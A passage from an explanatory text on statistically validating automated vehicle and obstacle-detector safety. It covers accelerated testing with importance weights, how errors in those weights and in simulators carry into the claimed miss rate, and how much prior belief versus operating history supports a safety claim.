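The short test needs fewer encounters because the engineers already knew which kinds were dangerous. The other 10,000 encounters in the test represent nearly all real ones. If the detector misses none of them, they support an upper limit of only 3 in 10,000 on the miss rate for ordinary obstacles, which is 300 times the estimated rate. One miss among them would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If the detector also misses a pale coat against low sun, and nobody thought to simulate that case more often, the short test will probably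 not reveal it.

In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *Nature* that a more elaborate version speeds up the testing of automated cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre when it would test the car most. The weights corrected for how rarely human drivers do the same. The team also tested a real car on a track while its computer received simulated traffic. If the same speed-up applied to deaths, it would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the speed-up applies to estimating a crash rate in modelled traffic, and the estimate is only as good as the model. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly strong inputs.

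Errors in the weights carry over directly to the claimed rate. If the weights assume that one obstacle in 10,000 is a person lying down, but the real figure is three, the true miss rate is three times the estimate. When a scenario unfolds over several moments, its weight is a product of one factor per moment, so small errors compound. Understating the frequency of another driver's action by 10% at each of 20 moments makes the final weight about eight times too small. The simulator can also introduce error. If the system misses real people twice as often as simulated ones, the true rate is double the estimate. Running more simulations reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not correct either kind of error.

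Operating records can supply the weights, i.e. how often each kind of obstacle occurs. To estimate the frequency of people lying on the track to within 20%, an operator has to log about 96 cases, which means logging roughly a million obstacles of all kinds. A camera can collect this log while a human drives. Retraining the detector doesn't invalidate the log, because it records only what is on the track.

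### How much of the claim the record supports

A claim built in any of these ways no longer rests on operating history alone. In the recalculation of RAND's figure, an assessor with a 90% belief starts at odds of 9 to 1, and 69 million death-free miles only have to raise those odds to 19 to 1, so the prior contributes far more than the record. To accept that prior, the assessor has to examine the safety subsystems, the verification and the development process, which a supplier relying only on operating history hoped to avoid.

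If the assessor has no prior belief, q is zero, and so is 2√q ÷ (1 + √q). The worst-case method then gives no guarantee about the next period of the same length as the record, however long the record is.
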